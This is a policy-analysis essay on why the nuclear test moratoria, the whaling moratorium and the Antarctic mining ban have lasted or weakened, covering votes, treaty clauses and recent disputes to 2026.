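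Reduced need best explains why testing stopped. The Soviet Union and the United States had been designing new warheads for an arms race that was ending, and they stopped testing within two years of each other, before they had a treaty or its monitoring network. Reduced need explains the years since less convincingly, because the arms race has partly resumed. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and is on course for more than 1,000 by 2030 (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*).

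Herzog and Parson suggest that simulation helps explain why experienced nuclear powers have not resumed testing. Scientists can now use computer models, laboratory experiments and old test data to check that warheads still work. The United States benefits most, since it carried out more than half of all nuclear tests and has the most data. Experts at a discussion reported in Defense News (Losey 2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

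The same argument works less well for China, which has conducted only about 45 tests. If new tests would help China catch up, it has a military reason to test. Simulation can't fully explain its restraint, and Chinese leaders presumably also consider how the United States, India and others would respond.

Monitoring makes restraint easier because each government can be fairly sure that its rivals are not conducting large tests. The treaty organisation has completed more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories, which detects shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. Floyd told Kommersant that the network can detect an explosion anywhere in the world equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about one-thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes.

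Work on the monitoring network began in 1997, so it cannot have caused the moratoria. North Korea showed that detection doesn't stop a government that doesn't mind being caught. Monitoring matters most to governments that would refrain from testing if they were sure others would too.

The effect of reputation is harder to measure. Russia's behaviour gives some support to Cleobury's view that breaking a long pause is politically damaging. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it said that it was only matching the United States and would not test unless Washington did. It evidently did not want to be the first to break the pause, but it could have made the same promise without caring about its reputation, simply because it feared a new round of American tests.

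Both motives probably contribute. The moratoria began because governments had less need to test, and they have lasted because a major power that resumed would gain little from its own tests and could lose a good deal from the tests other countries then ran. That calculation depends on each government believing that the others have really stopped, but not on a treaty being in force.

### The dispute over resuming tests

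That belief came into doubt in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied. The order was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests, while others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

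The State Department had publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, before Trump's order. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It alleged that China had "decoupled" the explosion by setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said that the United States was inventing excuses to resume its own tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*.

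Outside evidence has neither confirmed the American accusations nor cleared China. In an October 2026 speech, also published as *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that data from the treaty's network and other civilian stations were inconclusive. A small explosion could fall below the level that the network reliably detects. Negotiators in 1958 worried about the same gap in detection, which was much larger then. On-site inspectors might find radioactive traces, but they cannot be sent until the treaty is in force.

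As of late November 2026, no state was known to have resumed explosive nuclear testing. Kimball said in his September speech that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, although he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In October he said that no country was openly violating the treaty. On September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests.

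Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia would resume nuclear testing only if the United States did so first. Comănescu reports that in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian envoy, urged the nuclear states to observe their moratoria strictly. But Ulyanov thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, and he said Russia would respond in proportion to any other country's tests.

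After a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The promise is general, but the dialogue could cover testing. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* describes a more practical idea. In informal discussions, Chinese officials raised the possibility of the United States and China visiting each other's nuclear facilities, and an American source said the United States would consider including test sites.

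In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains the country's warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China visit each other's subcritical experiments and use radiation detectors to check that no chain reaction had taken place. Such visits could address the problem of small tests without waiting for all 44 ratifications, but they would not detect a test at a secret site or show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

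### Whether the restraint is hardening or weakening

More than nine years have passed since North Korea's last test, the longest interval without a known nuclear explosion since 1945. Countries are still joining the treaty, and Floyd expects another ratification by early 2027. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, but it completed the last of its 32 monitoring stations and laboratories a month later and still sends their data to Vienna.

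The countries most able to test, however, are less committed than they were ten years ago. Russia withdrew its ratification, raising the number still missing from eight to nine, and the United States has said it will not seek to ratify. The US president has threatened to test, and Russia has said it would follow. The new members are mostly countries like Tonga, which had no means of testing and so gave up very little.

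The moratoria are still in place but have not become a binding ban, and they now depend more on each other. North Korea's six tests didn't end them because the major powers didn't feel obliged to respond, but Russia has promised to respond to an American test. Floyd fears a "domino effect" in which other countries resume testing or test for the first time. A confirmed secret test by China could have a similar result, since Trump has already justified his order by pointing to what other countries are allegedly doing.

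## The moratorium on commercial whaling

The whaling moratorium is part of a treaty, so only a vote of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can lift it, whereas a government can drop a pledge not to test nuclear weapons whenever it likes. The countries that want to hunt whales have sought a vote to lift the moratorium since the early 1990s. They came closest in 2006, when a non-binding statement passed by one vote.

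### The Commission and the vote of 1982

Fifteen governments signed the whaling convention in 1946 to stop their fleets from exhausting the stocks they all depended on. They created the Commission to set catch limits, which it writes into the Schedule, a set of binding rules attached to the convention. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a change to the Schedule needs three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Any country may join, even if it has never hunted whales.

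For decades the Commission set its catch limits far too high. Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium, and the United States and others pressed for one at the Commission over the next ten years. They lacked the votes until more non-whaling countries joined the Commission, whose membership grew from about 15 in the early 1970s to nearly 40 in 1982.

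In July 1982 the Commission adopted a proposal from the Seychelles by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The proposal needed three quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24, so it passed with one vote to spare. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against.

According to the IWC's own history of the moratorium, the commission adopted it mainly because uncertain data made it hard for members to agree on safe limits, and because they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

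### What paragraph 10(e) requires

The moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* gives the text as the members adopted it. The paragraph sets the commercial catch limit for every stock at zero for the 1985/86 season at sea, the 1986 season on the coasts "and thereafter". The Commission must keep the provision "under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 "at the latest", it must fully assess how the decision has affected the whales and "consider modification of this provision" and whether to set different limits.

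The 1990 deadline applies only to the assessment. If the Commission had ignored it, it would have failed in its duty, but the catch limits would have stayed at zero. The paragraph also requires the Commission only to "consider" other limits, so a member that read the assessment, listened to the debate and voted to keep the limits at zero would have met the requirement.

The word "thereafter" meant that from 1986 the zero limits carried over from year to year without a vote. The same 1982 amendments set most other limits for only one season, such as 7,072 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere for 1982/83, so members had to negotiate new ones every year.

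The Commission has also used the opposite rule for the quotas that let some indigenous communities hunt for subsistence. For many years, these quotas expired at regular intervals unless three quarters of the votes renewed them. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked renewal of the bowhead whale quota for Alaskan and Russian native peoples, and the Commission restored it only at a special meeting five months later. If paragraph 10(e) had contained an expiry date, opponents could have ended the moratorium in the same way. Even if all 25 governments that voted for the moratorium in 1982 had voted to renew it, the seven that voted against it would have needed only two more allies to block renewal.

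### A formula for safe catches

The Commission's Scientific Committee began the assessment in the 1980s, and by 1990 it had found that some stocks could sustain hunting under quotas. Its members did not want to return to the old way of setting quotas, which needed better data than anyone had. They spent more than eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, and tested it on simulated whale populations, including some in which the counts were wrong or the whales bred more slowly than expected.

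The procedure needs only the record of past catches and estimates of the number of whales alive, with their margins of error. At its core is a simple rule:

Catch limit = 3μ(D − 0.54)P, or zero if D is 0.54 or less

P is the number of whales in the stock, D is P as a fraction of the stock's size before whaling, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow. Suppose μ is 0.02 and a stock that once had 62,500 whales now has 50,000, so D is 0.8. The limit is then 3 × 0.02 × (0.8 − 0.54) × 50,000, or 780 whales. If the stock falls to 37,500, D is 0.6 and the limit drops to 135 whales, and no hunting is allowed if the stock falls below 33,750.

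Nobody knows the three quantities exactly, so the procedure calculates a range of possible limits and picks one a little below the middle. Poor data therefore tend to lower the limit. If about eight years pass without a new survey, the limit shrinks each year until it reaches zero. Under the formula, whalers have to keep showing that a stock can withstand hunting, which answers much of the concern about uncertain data.

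The committee unanimously recommended the core of the procedure in 1992, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the committee, resigned, asking what the point of the committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous advice with contempt. The Commission accepted the procedure a year later, but it has never written it into the Schedule or used it to set a commercial catch.

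### The talks on inspection

Members had agreed not to use the formula until they also had a system of inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to the limits. They called the whole package the Revised Management Scheme. A working group started on it in 1994.

Opponents of whaling had good reason to insist on inspection. In 1993 and 1994 Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had falsified their catch reports for decades. In the Southern Hemisphere the fleets had killed about 48,000 humpback whales and reported fewer than 3,000. The Soviet Union had placed its own inspectors on the ships, but they were little protection against cheating by the government itself.

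The talks lasted twelve years. According to the IWC's account, members disagreed about how many vessels should carry international observers, how to track the boats, whether to keep a DNA register to identify illegal meat, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise. Whaling would resume only in national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years, generally with observers and inspectors on board. Paragraph 10(e), which imposed the moratorium and had no end date, would become invalid on a specified day.

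Some governments objected to any link between agreeing on inspection and lifting the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would have lifted the moratorium, but the proposal lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions. Members then rejected one plan for how to continue by 26 votes to 2, with 27 abstentions, and adopted another by 25 to 3, with 28 abstentions. The working group reported an impasse in 2006, and the Commission scheduled no further work.

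Finishing the scheme would have removed the last agreed obstacle to a hunt, so governments that opposed all whaling lost nothing by asking for stricter terms. Whaling governments had little reason to pay for observers and DNA tests without a promise that they could then hunt. Even fully resolving the disputes over cost and observers would not have changed these incentives.

### The compromise of 2010 and Japan's last proposal

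In 2010, after three years of talks, the Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a different bargain. For ten years the Commission would authorise limited whaling by the countries that were already hunting, and in exchange those countries would kill far fewer whales. Paragraph 10(e) would stay in the Schedule throughout. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, blames the plan's failure on campaigners and the Australian press, who described it as the end of the moratorium.

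Joji Morishita's account of the plan's terms suggests that the dispute was not only about how many whales were killed. Anti-whaling governments rejected a proposal that promised fewer deaths because it would have required the Commission to approve the killing. Morishita has represented Japan at the Commission, so he is not a neutral source. Opponents could reasonably reply that the plan rewarded countries for having evaded the moratorium and might not have ended after ten years.

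Japan made its last attempt to loosen the moratorium in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018. It asked for catch limits on abundant stocks, a new committee on sustainable whaling and a voting rule that would let some changes pass by simple majority. The proposal lost 41 to 27, with 2 abstentions. At the same meeting, Digital Journal reported, 40 countries backed a non-binding declaration that described whaling as no longer a necessary economic activity, and 27 opposed it. Japan announced in December that it was leaving the International Whaling Commission.

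### The voting arithmetic

A change to the Schedule needs three quarters of the votes cast, so it must have at least three votes in favour for every vote against. If all 89 members vote, it takes 67 votes to lift the moratorium and 23 to keep it. If only 60 vote, it takes 45 to lift it and 16 to keep it.

| Vote | For | Against | Three quarters of votes cast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1982 | 25 | 7 | 24 | Adopted |
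| Japan's inspection scheme and end to the moratorium, 2005 | 23 | 29 | 39 | Rejected |
| Statement that the moratorium is no longer necessary, 2006 | 33 | 32 | 49 | Adopted, since it was non-binding and needed only a simple majority |
| Japan's proposal to resume whaling, 2018 | 27 | 41 | 51 | Rejected |
| South Atlantic whale sanctuary, 2024 | 40 | 14 | 41 | Rejected |

Neither of Japan's proposals won even a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule cannot explain why they failed, though it probably discouraged other attempts. Japan's side won a majority only once, on St Kitts in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a statement that the moratorium was no longer necessary and that whales were depleting fish stocks (Taipei Times, 2006). An Australian senator, Rachel Siewert, said that Japan needed 53 votes to lift the moratorium itself (Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*),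 which was 20 more than the statement received.

The arithmetic also makes recruiting new members a poor way to lift the moratorium but a good way to block other changes. Stanway reported in *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* (2024) that 14 countries blocked a proposed sanctuary that 40 supported. It would have passed if one opponent had abstained. Absences can also reduce a proposal's support. When the sanctuary fell four votes short in Hobart in 2026, Greenpeace told dpa that Finland and Luxembourg supported it but had not attended, although their votes alone would not have closed the gap.

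Japan has been accused of recruiting members with aid. When asked in 2024 about a possible exchange of votes for money, Daven Joseph, the commissioner for Antigua and Barbuda, pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese assistance over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?" OceanCare, a Swiss marine conservation group that campaigns against whaling, recounts the exchange in *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*. The remark doesn't prove that Japan bought any particular vote, but Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially and has no fleet.

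### How three countries went on whaling

Norway objected to paragraph 10(e) in time, so the moratorium has never bound it. Norway still stopped commercial hunting after the 1987 season under foreign pressure, then resumed in 1993.

Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium applied to it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. Many members disputed whether a country could do this, but the Commission readmitted Iceland by one vote. Iceland promised not to hunt commercially before 2006, or after that while the inspection talks were making progress. The talks collapsed in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October.

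Japan objected to the moratorium but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under the exception for research, mostly in the Antarctic, and by 2006 planned to kill nearly 1,000 whales a year there. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the permits for the Antarctic hunt were not for scientific research. After leaving the Commission in 2019, Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic and began to hunt commercially in its own waters.

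| Country | Way out of the moratorium | Commercial whaling resumed | Recent catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection | 1993 | 418 minke whales in 2026; quota 1,641 |
| Iceland | Reservation on rejoining | 2006 | 80 fin whales by September 9, 2026; quota 150 |
| Japan | Withdrawal from the convention | 2019 | About 290 whales in 2023, mostly Bryde's and minke |

The Norwegian catch figure comes from Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) and the Icelandic one from The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Stanway reports that the three countries together caught 825 whales in 2023. That is little more than 1 per cent of the yearly kill in the 1960s. It is also far below the Commission's 1982/83 catch limit of 7,072 minke whales for the Southern Hemisphere alone.

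Norway's whale catch is low because few fishermen still hunt and demand for the meat is weak, not because of the moratorium. Norway raised its quota by 235 whales for 2026, which officials described as carrying over unused quota from earlier years (IceNews' *Norway faces concerns as whaling quota increases for 2026* (2026)). Its whalers then caught about a quarter of what they were allowed.

These ways out have probably helped the moratorium to last, because the governments that most wanted to lift it can now hunt without the Commission's permission. When Japan left, the pro-whaling side also lost a vote and its most active negotiator, although environmental groups told dpa that African and Caribbean allies now look after Japan's interests.

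Japan may still have obligations under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to cooperate in conserving marine mammals and, for whales, to work through the appropriate international organisations. In 2024 the Commission voted 37 to 12, with 8 abstentions, to adopt a European Union resolution recalling this duty, according to *Lima, the review* by the French environmental group Robin des Bois. Norway's hunt does not violate the moratorium, because its objection is valid under the whaling convention, although Robin des Bois says that all three countries hunt in violation of it.

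### Whether the whales have recovered

Some whales have recovered well. Morishita quotes a 2013 statement on the Commission's website that only two species of large whale were in danger of extinction, the North Atlantic and North Pacific right whales. Humpback numbers were rising in most areas with good data, in some by about 10 per cent a year. The Antarctic had several hundred thousand minke whales, but its blue whales were still scarce.

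The moratorium mainly ended the legal hunting of minke and Bryde's whales, along with smaller numbers of fin, sei and sperm whales. It did not change the rules for the species that whalers had depleted most, the blue, humpback and right whales, which the Commission's tables from 1982 already list as protected. OceanCare's *IWC70* treats the recovery of some populations as proof that the moratorium worked, but the tables suggest a more modest conclusion.

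The moratorium may still have helped species that were already protected. Soviet crews had killed protected whales while hunting legal ones, and keeping fleets in port prevents this. But the humpbacks' recovery is due in good part to protection that began in the 1960s, and North Atlantic right whales remain in danger despite many decades of protection. Ships and fishing gear now kill more of them than hunters do.

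### Two readings of the same paragraph

Whaling governments say that the Commission imposed the moratorium to allow time for research and then ignored the results. Morishita supports this with statements from countries that wanted a moratorium. In 1974 the United States asked for a ten-year moratorium because the data were poor. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". In the 1982 debate Spain called the proposal "just a temporary interruption of the activity", and the Seychelles insisted that it was about catch limits.

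He also compares paragraph 10(e) with the rule that created the Southern Ocean Sanctuary around Antarctica in 1994. That rule forbids commercial whaling there "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales. The Commission could evidently write a ban that did not depend on scientific findings, and it had not done so in 1982. Because of the sanctuary, lifting the moratorium would not reopen the Antarctic to commercial whaling unless members also passed a second three-quarters vote.

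The statements are good evidence that supporters presented the measure as temporary, but they don't show that the Commission had to lift it. Morishita writes that paragraph 10(e) requires catch limits other than zero, but the text only requires members to consider them. The British statements he quotes said that whaling might resume if the stocks could bear it and if satisfactory methods of killing were available. He doesn't discuss the second condition, which shows that animal welfare was part of one leading supporter's case before the vote, even though paragraph 10(e) doesn't mention it.

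Opponents of lifting the moratorium cite uncertainty about whale stocks, which was a strong argument in 1982 but is weaker now for the stocks that scientists have counted well. The IWC noted during the inspection talks that the formula could then produce catch limits for very few stocks, so lifting the moratorium would have left most limits at zero. The Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* adds that whales face more threats from human activity than they did in the 1980s. Those threats could justify smaller catches, but they don't obviously require a ban on all commercial whaling.

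The argument about cheating and enforcement is more durable. The Soviet record shows that governments can hide catches, and the Commission still has no agreed international inspection scheme. Today's whaling countries have also given opponents some reason to distrust them. Norway uses the Commission's formula but aims to leave stocks at 60 per cent of their original size instead of 72 per cent, which allows larger catches. In a 2024 resolution, the Commission criticised catches at levels "less conservative" than those it accepts (EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*).

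The animal welfare objection is different because surveys of whale numbers cannot settle it. The British minister marking the Hobart meeting called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel", Defra reported. Many governments now share that view, so for them the moratorium, which began partly as risk management, is now in effect a permanent ban.

### Whether the moratorium has ossified

The first test for ossification is whether the moratorium has continued after its own condition for ending was met. On the narrowest reading of paragraph 10(e), the Commission met that condition in the 1990s, when it had assessed important stocks and considered other limits, but this was never going to end the moratorium. If the real condition was a safe way to set catches, the Commission met it in 1994 by accepting the formula, but by then it had also begun to demand inspection. The whaling states can fairly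 complain that members added a requirement and then failed to agree on how to satisfy it.

The second test is whether most of those bound by the rules want a change that the rules prevent. Judging by the votes, they don't. Japan lost by 6 votes in 2005 and by 14 in 2018. Even the 33 governments that won in 2006 were fewer than half of the Commission's 70 or so members. The three-quarters rule would have protected the moratorium against a hostile majority, but apart from that 2006 statement it has not been needed. The whaling nations, which are the ones that gave something up, would answer differently.

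At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, proposed a programme on the "sustainable use" of whales. According to OceanCare, it included a task force to look at putting the catch formula into operation. This was Antigua and Barbuda's third such proposal, after one it withdrew in 2024 and one it failed to bring to a vote in 2022. In *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, a report from the meeting for the German campaign group Pro Wildlife, Kämmerer (2026) explains that the sanctuary needed a three-quarters majority because it would have changed the Schedule. The whaling proposal was an ordinary resolution and needed only a simple majority, but its supporters withdrew it on the last day, which suggests that they didn't have one. Alberts reported after the meeting that the moratorium remains in force.

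Support for whaling is also weakening in Iceland, one of the three countries that still hunt. Its government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 that would ban whaling permanently. If the bill passes, Icelandic law will prohibit whaling even though the country's reservation to paragraph 10(e) still exempts it from the moratorium.

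## The ban on mining in Antarctica

Nobody has ever mined Antarctica commercially, but the governments that banned mining there in 1991 had meant to allow it. They spent about ten years negotiating rules for mining, and a voluntary pause was supposed to last only until the rules were ready.

The ban is part of the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol. It took effect in 1998 and has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048.

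### The freeze on territorial claims

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but kept the option of making their own.

In 1948 the United States proposed putting Antarctica under a UN trusteeship or a joint government of the countries that claimed territory there, but only two countries supported it. Chile suggested that everyone freeze their claims and objections for five to ten years instead. During the International Geophysical Year, a scientific project of 1957–58, governments similarly agreed that research would not affect anyone's legal position. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 then extended the freeze for as long as the treaty lasts.

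The freeze leaves every claim as strong or weak as it was in 1959. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force, such as building a station, can support a new claim or enlarge an old one. Herzog and Parson argue that this removed the incentive to set up bases just to strengthen a claim.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did not settle who could license a mine or collect royalties from it. The negotiators thought minerals were too controversial to deal with and left them out.

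### The voluntary pause and the 1988 convention

Companies became interested in Antarctic minerals in the 1970s, but they were reluctant to invest without a legal regime. By 1977 the treaty's consultative parties, the states that make decisions under it, had agreed to negotiate one and to hold off voluntarily on exploration and mining in the meantime. Today the consultative parties are the twelve founders and seventeen other countries that do substantial research in Antarctica.

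The pause was partly a bargaining moratorium, and the parties seemed close to ending it in June 1988, when they unanimously adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. The convention would have allowed a mining project outside protected areas after a rigorous environmental assessment, if the parties agreed by consensus that the project would do no significant harm. Nineteen states signed it.

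Environmental groups had grown much stronger during the negotiations, and they campaigned to make Antarctica a "world park" with no mining. Early in 1989 the supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground and spilled oil off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* did the same in Alaska. The two spills turned public opinion against mining, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Environmental Protocol*. Later that year Australia and France announced that they would not ratify the convention, which could not take effect without them.

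### Why the pause ended in a ban

The convention needed the consent of countries that had had ten years to change their minds. Opinion turned against mining during the pause, as it turned against dumping radioactive waste at sea during the moratorium on dumping. A quicker negotiation might have produced mining rules before the environmental campaign was strong enough to stop them.

The convention's failure also left the pause without a clear purpose, because the parties had agreed to it only for the duration of the talks. Opponents of mining therefore had good reason to want something binding. Australia and France pushed for a full environmental protocol in place of the convention, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. No company had a mine in Antarctica, which must have made the change easier to accept.

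In 1990 the US Congress made it illegal for Americans to take part in or finance Antarctic mining, and endorsed a permanent ban. But President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted to keep the option of mining later, and in 1991 it objected to the draft protocol. The other parties needed American agreement, so they added a clause that would let countries leave under certain conditions. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) reports that the administration acknowledged at a congressional hearing in 1992 that it had refused to sign a ban that countries could not leave.

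The parties adopted the Protocol in Madrid on October 4, 1991. It could take effect only after every state that was a consultative party at the time had ratified it, which took until 1998.

### Articles 7 and 25

Article 7 of the Protocol states the ban in one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited" (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). The Protocol doesn't define "scientific research". It allows no reservations, so a country cannot exempt itself from the ban when it joins, the way Iceland did with the whaling moratorium.

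Under Article 25, the parties can amend the Protocol, including the ban, at any time before or after 2048, but only if the consultative parties agree unanimously and all of them then ratify the amendment.

Once the Protocol has been in force for fifty years, any consultative party may also request a conference to review how it is working. The other parties must then hold one as soon as practicable. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, if that majority includes three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991.

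Once adopted, the amendment enters into force only if three quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including every state that was a consultative party in 1991. Each of those 1991 parties can therefore still block the amendment by not ratifying it, although it can no longer block adoption at the conference. An ordinary amendment requires consensus, but a vote at a review conference does not. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, by William Muntean of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, overlooks this difference when it says the parties would have to agree on mining rules by consensus.

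The ban also cannot be lifted unless a binding legal regime is in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether a mining project is acceptable, and on what terms. The regime must fully protect the interests of both the countries with territorial claims and those that reject them. Any proposal at a review conference to change Article 7 has to include such a regime. Its drafters would have to reopen the ownership questions that the 1959 freeze was designed to avoid. Herzog and Parson note that the drafters could adopt the 1988 convention instead of starting again.

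The Protocol includes an exit clause that the United States demanded. If an amendment to lift the ban has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later.

The Protocol gives an amendment three years from the "date of its adoption" to take effect, so a party cannot leave under this clause unless the conference has first adopted the amendment by the majorities described above. A country that wants to mine alone therefore cannot use the clause. Herzog and Parson write instead that a party may leave if a mining regime is "proposed" and then fails to take effect, which would mean that one government could escape the ban by making a proposal it knew the others would reject.

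| Route | Earliest date | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Any time | All consultative parties, both to adopt it and to ratify it |
| Amendment at a review conference | 2048, if a consultative party asks for a conference | To adopt it: a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the consultative parties of 1991. To ratify it: three quarters of the current consultative parties, including all those of 1991 |
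| Withdrawal | About 2053 | Nobody at that stage, but a conference must have adopted a mining regime that failed to take effect within three years |

The exit clause weakens the veto. If a conference adopted a mining regime in 2050 and Australia refused to ratify it, the ban would formally survive, but from 2053 any country could give notice of withdrawal. By 2055 that country could be free of both the ban and the Protocol's rules on waste and wildlife. Australia might then prefer to ratify the mining rules, so that at least some limits applied. A country that wants to keep the ban is much safer if it can defeat the amendment at the conference, which requires just over a quarter of the 1991 states to oppose it.

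### The claim that the ban expires in 2048

The fifty years end in 2048, which is why people often mistakenly think the ban expires then. CleanTechnica's *Antarctic Treaty Protocol On Environmental Protection Bans Fossil Fuel & Mineral Exploitation* (2018), for example, reports that the Protocol banned mining "until 2048".

The ban has a review clause rather than a sunset clause, so nothing happens automatically in 2048. A government could wait until 2060 to request a review conference, and if the conference adopted nothing, the ban would stay in force.

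In 2016 all 29 consultative parties resolved to "retain and continue to implement" the ban, partly in response to media reports that it would expire, according to Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban*. They reaffirmed it in Helsinki in 2023. The American embassy in South Africa told Daily Maverick (2024) that the Helsinki resolution says the ban does not expire "in 2048 or any other year", and that three quarters of the consultative parties had co-sponsored the proposal.

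Neither resolution is binding, and a promise not to mine is easy to make when nobody is ready to mine. Still, if even half of those co-sponsors held the same view at a review conference, they could probably block an amendment.

The 2048 date may affect behaviour even though the ban does not expire. The Antarctic governance specialist Alan Hemmings and the political scientist Patrick Flamm argued in 2022 that a possible review acts as a "twinkling green light" for mining. A government that expects the rules to change has a reason to look for oil now. China's main economic interest in the region is currently krill and other marine life, but *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), published by the Polish research centre OSW, suggests that China may turn to minerals after 2048.

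### The dispute over Russian surveys

Russia's state mineral explorer, Rosgeo, has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for years. In February 2020 it announced that it had found potential oil and gas resources of 70 billion tons, or about 500 billion barrels. That would equal more than thirteen years of world oil consumption, but the figure was an estimate from surveys, not a proven reserve.

The Protocol forbids prospecting but allows science. Critics call these surveys prospecting. Rosgeo says they are science, and the South African government, whose ports its ship has used, agrees. The methods alone can't show which they are, because geologists studying the continent's history and oil companies looking for places to drill can both use seismic surveys.

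The abandoned 1988 convention defined prospecting, but the Protocol does not. In Daily Maverick's *US Senate chair* (2026), Hemmings describes prospecting as "identifying areas of mineral resource potential for possible exploration and development". By that definition, whether an activity counts as prospecting depends mostly on its purpose, and Rosgeo's 2020 announcement is some evidence of a commercial purpose. It isn't conclusive, because the US Geological Survey also published reviews of Antarctic petroleum between 1974 and 1991, and no mining followed.

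The dispute grew in 2024, when a British parliamentary inquiry heard evidence about Russian surveys in the Weddell Sea, which Argentina, Britain and Chile all claim. Chile's president promised to oppose any attempt at mining. The United States had already sanctioned Rosgeo's survey ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, that February, as part of its measures against Russian energy projects rather than to enforce the Protocol.

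In February 2026 Jim Risch, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, said that Russia had reportedly carried out commercial exploration in breach of the Antarctic Treaty. Hemmings thinks Russia's surveys break the Protocol rather than the 1959 treaty, which doesn't mention mining. He also says the surveys are not exploration, which would involve drilling or digging.

More evidence came out in May 2026, when Russia reported to the consultative meeting in Hiroshima that the *Karpinsky* had done seismic work between the Amundsen and Ross seas in the 2024–25 season. This area is off Marie Byrd Land, the only part of the continent that no country claims. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found that the ship's tracking signal placed it in Russian and Baltic waters during those months, and concluded that the ship had faked its position to hide a search for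 oil and gas. However, American and EU sanctions gave its operators another reason to hide its location.

The Protocol requires parties to report any activity that they think affects its aims. A government that disputes another's reading of Article 7 can also ask for talks and, if the two haven't agreed within twelve months on how to settle the dispute, take it to a tribunal. No government appears to have done this over the Russian surveys.

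Inspection is of limited use for detecting prospecting by ship. Consultative parties may inspect any station in Antarctica without warning, but according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, they may inspect ships only at places in Antarctica where the ships load or unload cargo or people. A ship that surveys the seabed and then sails home may never stop at such a place. Even if inspectors got on board, they would find the same equipment whether the ship was doing research or prospecting.

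The Hiroshima meeting also showed how hard it is to get all the consultative parties to agree. China and Russia blocked a proposal to give emperor penguins special protection. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that an overwhelming majority supported the proposal. The parties also failed to approve Canada, Belarus and Turkey as new consultative parties. Because the parties must agree unanimously, no one group can weaken the mining ban before 2048, but the others would also be unable to add a definition of prospecting if Russia objected.

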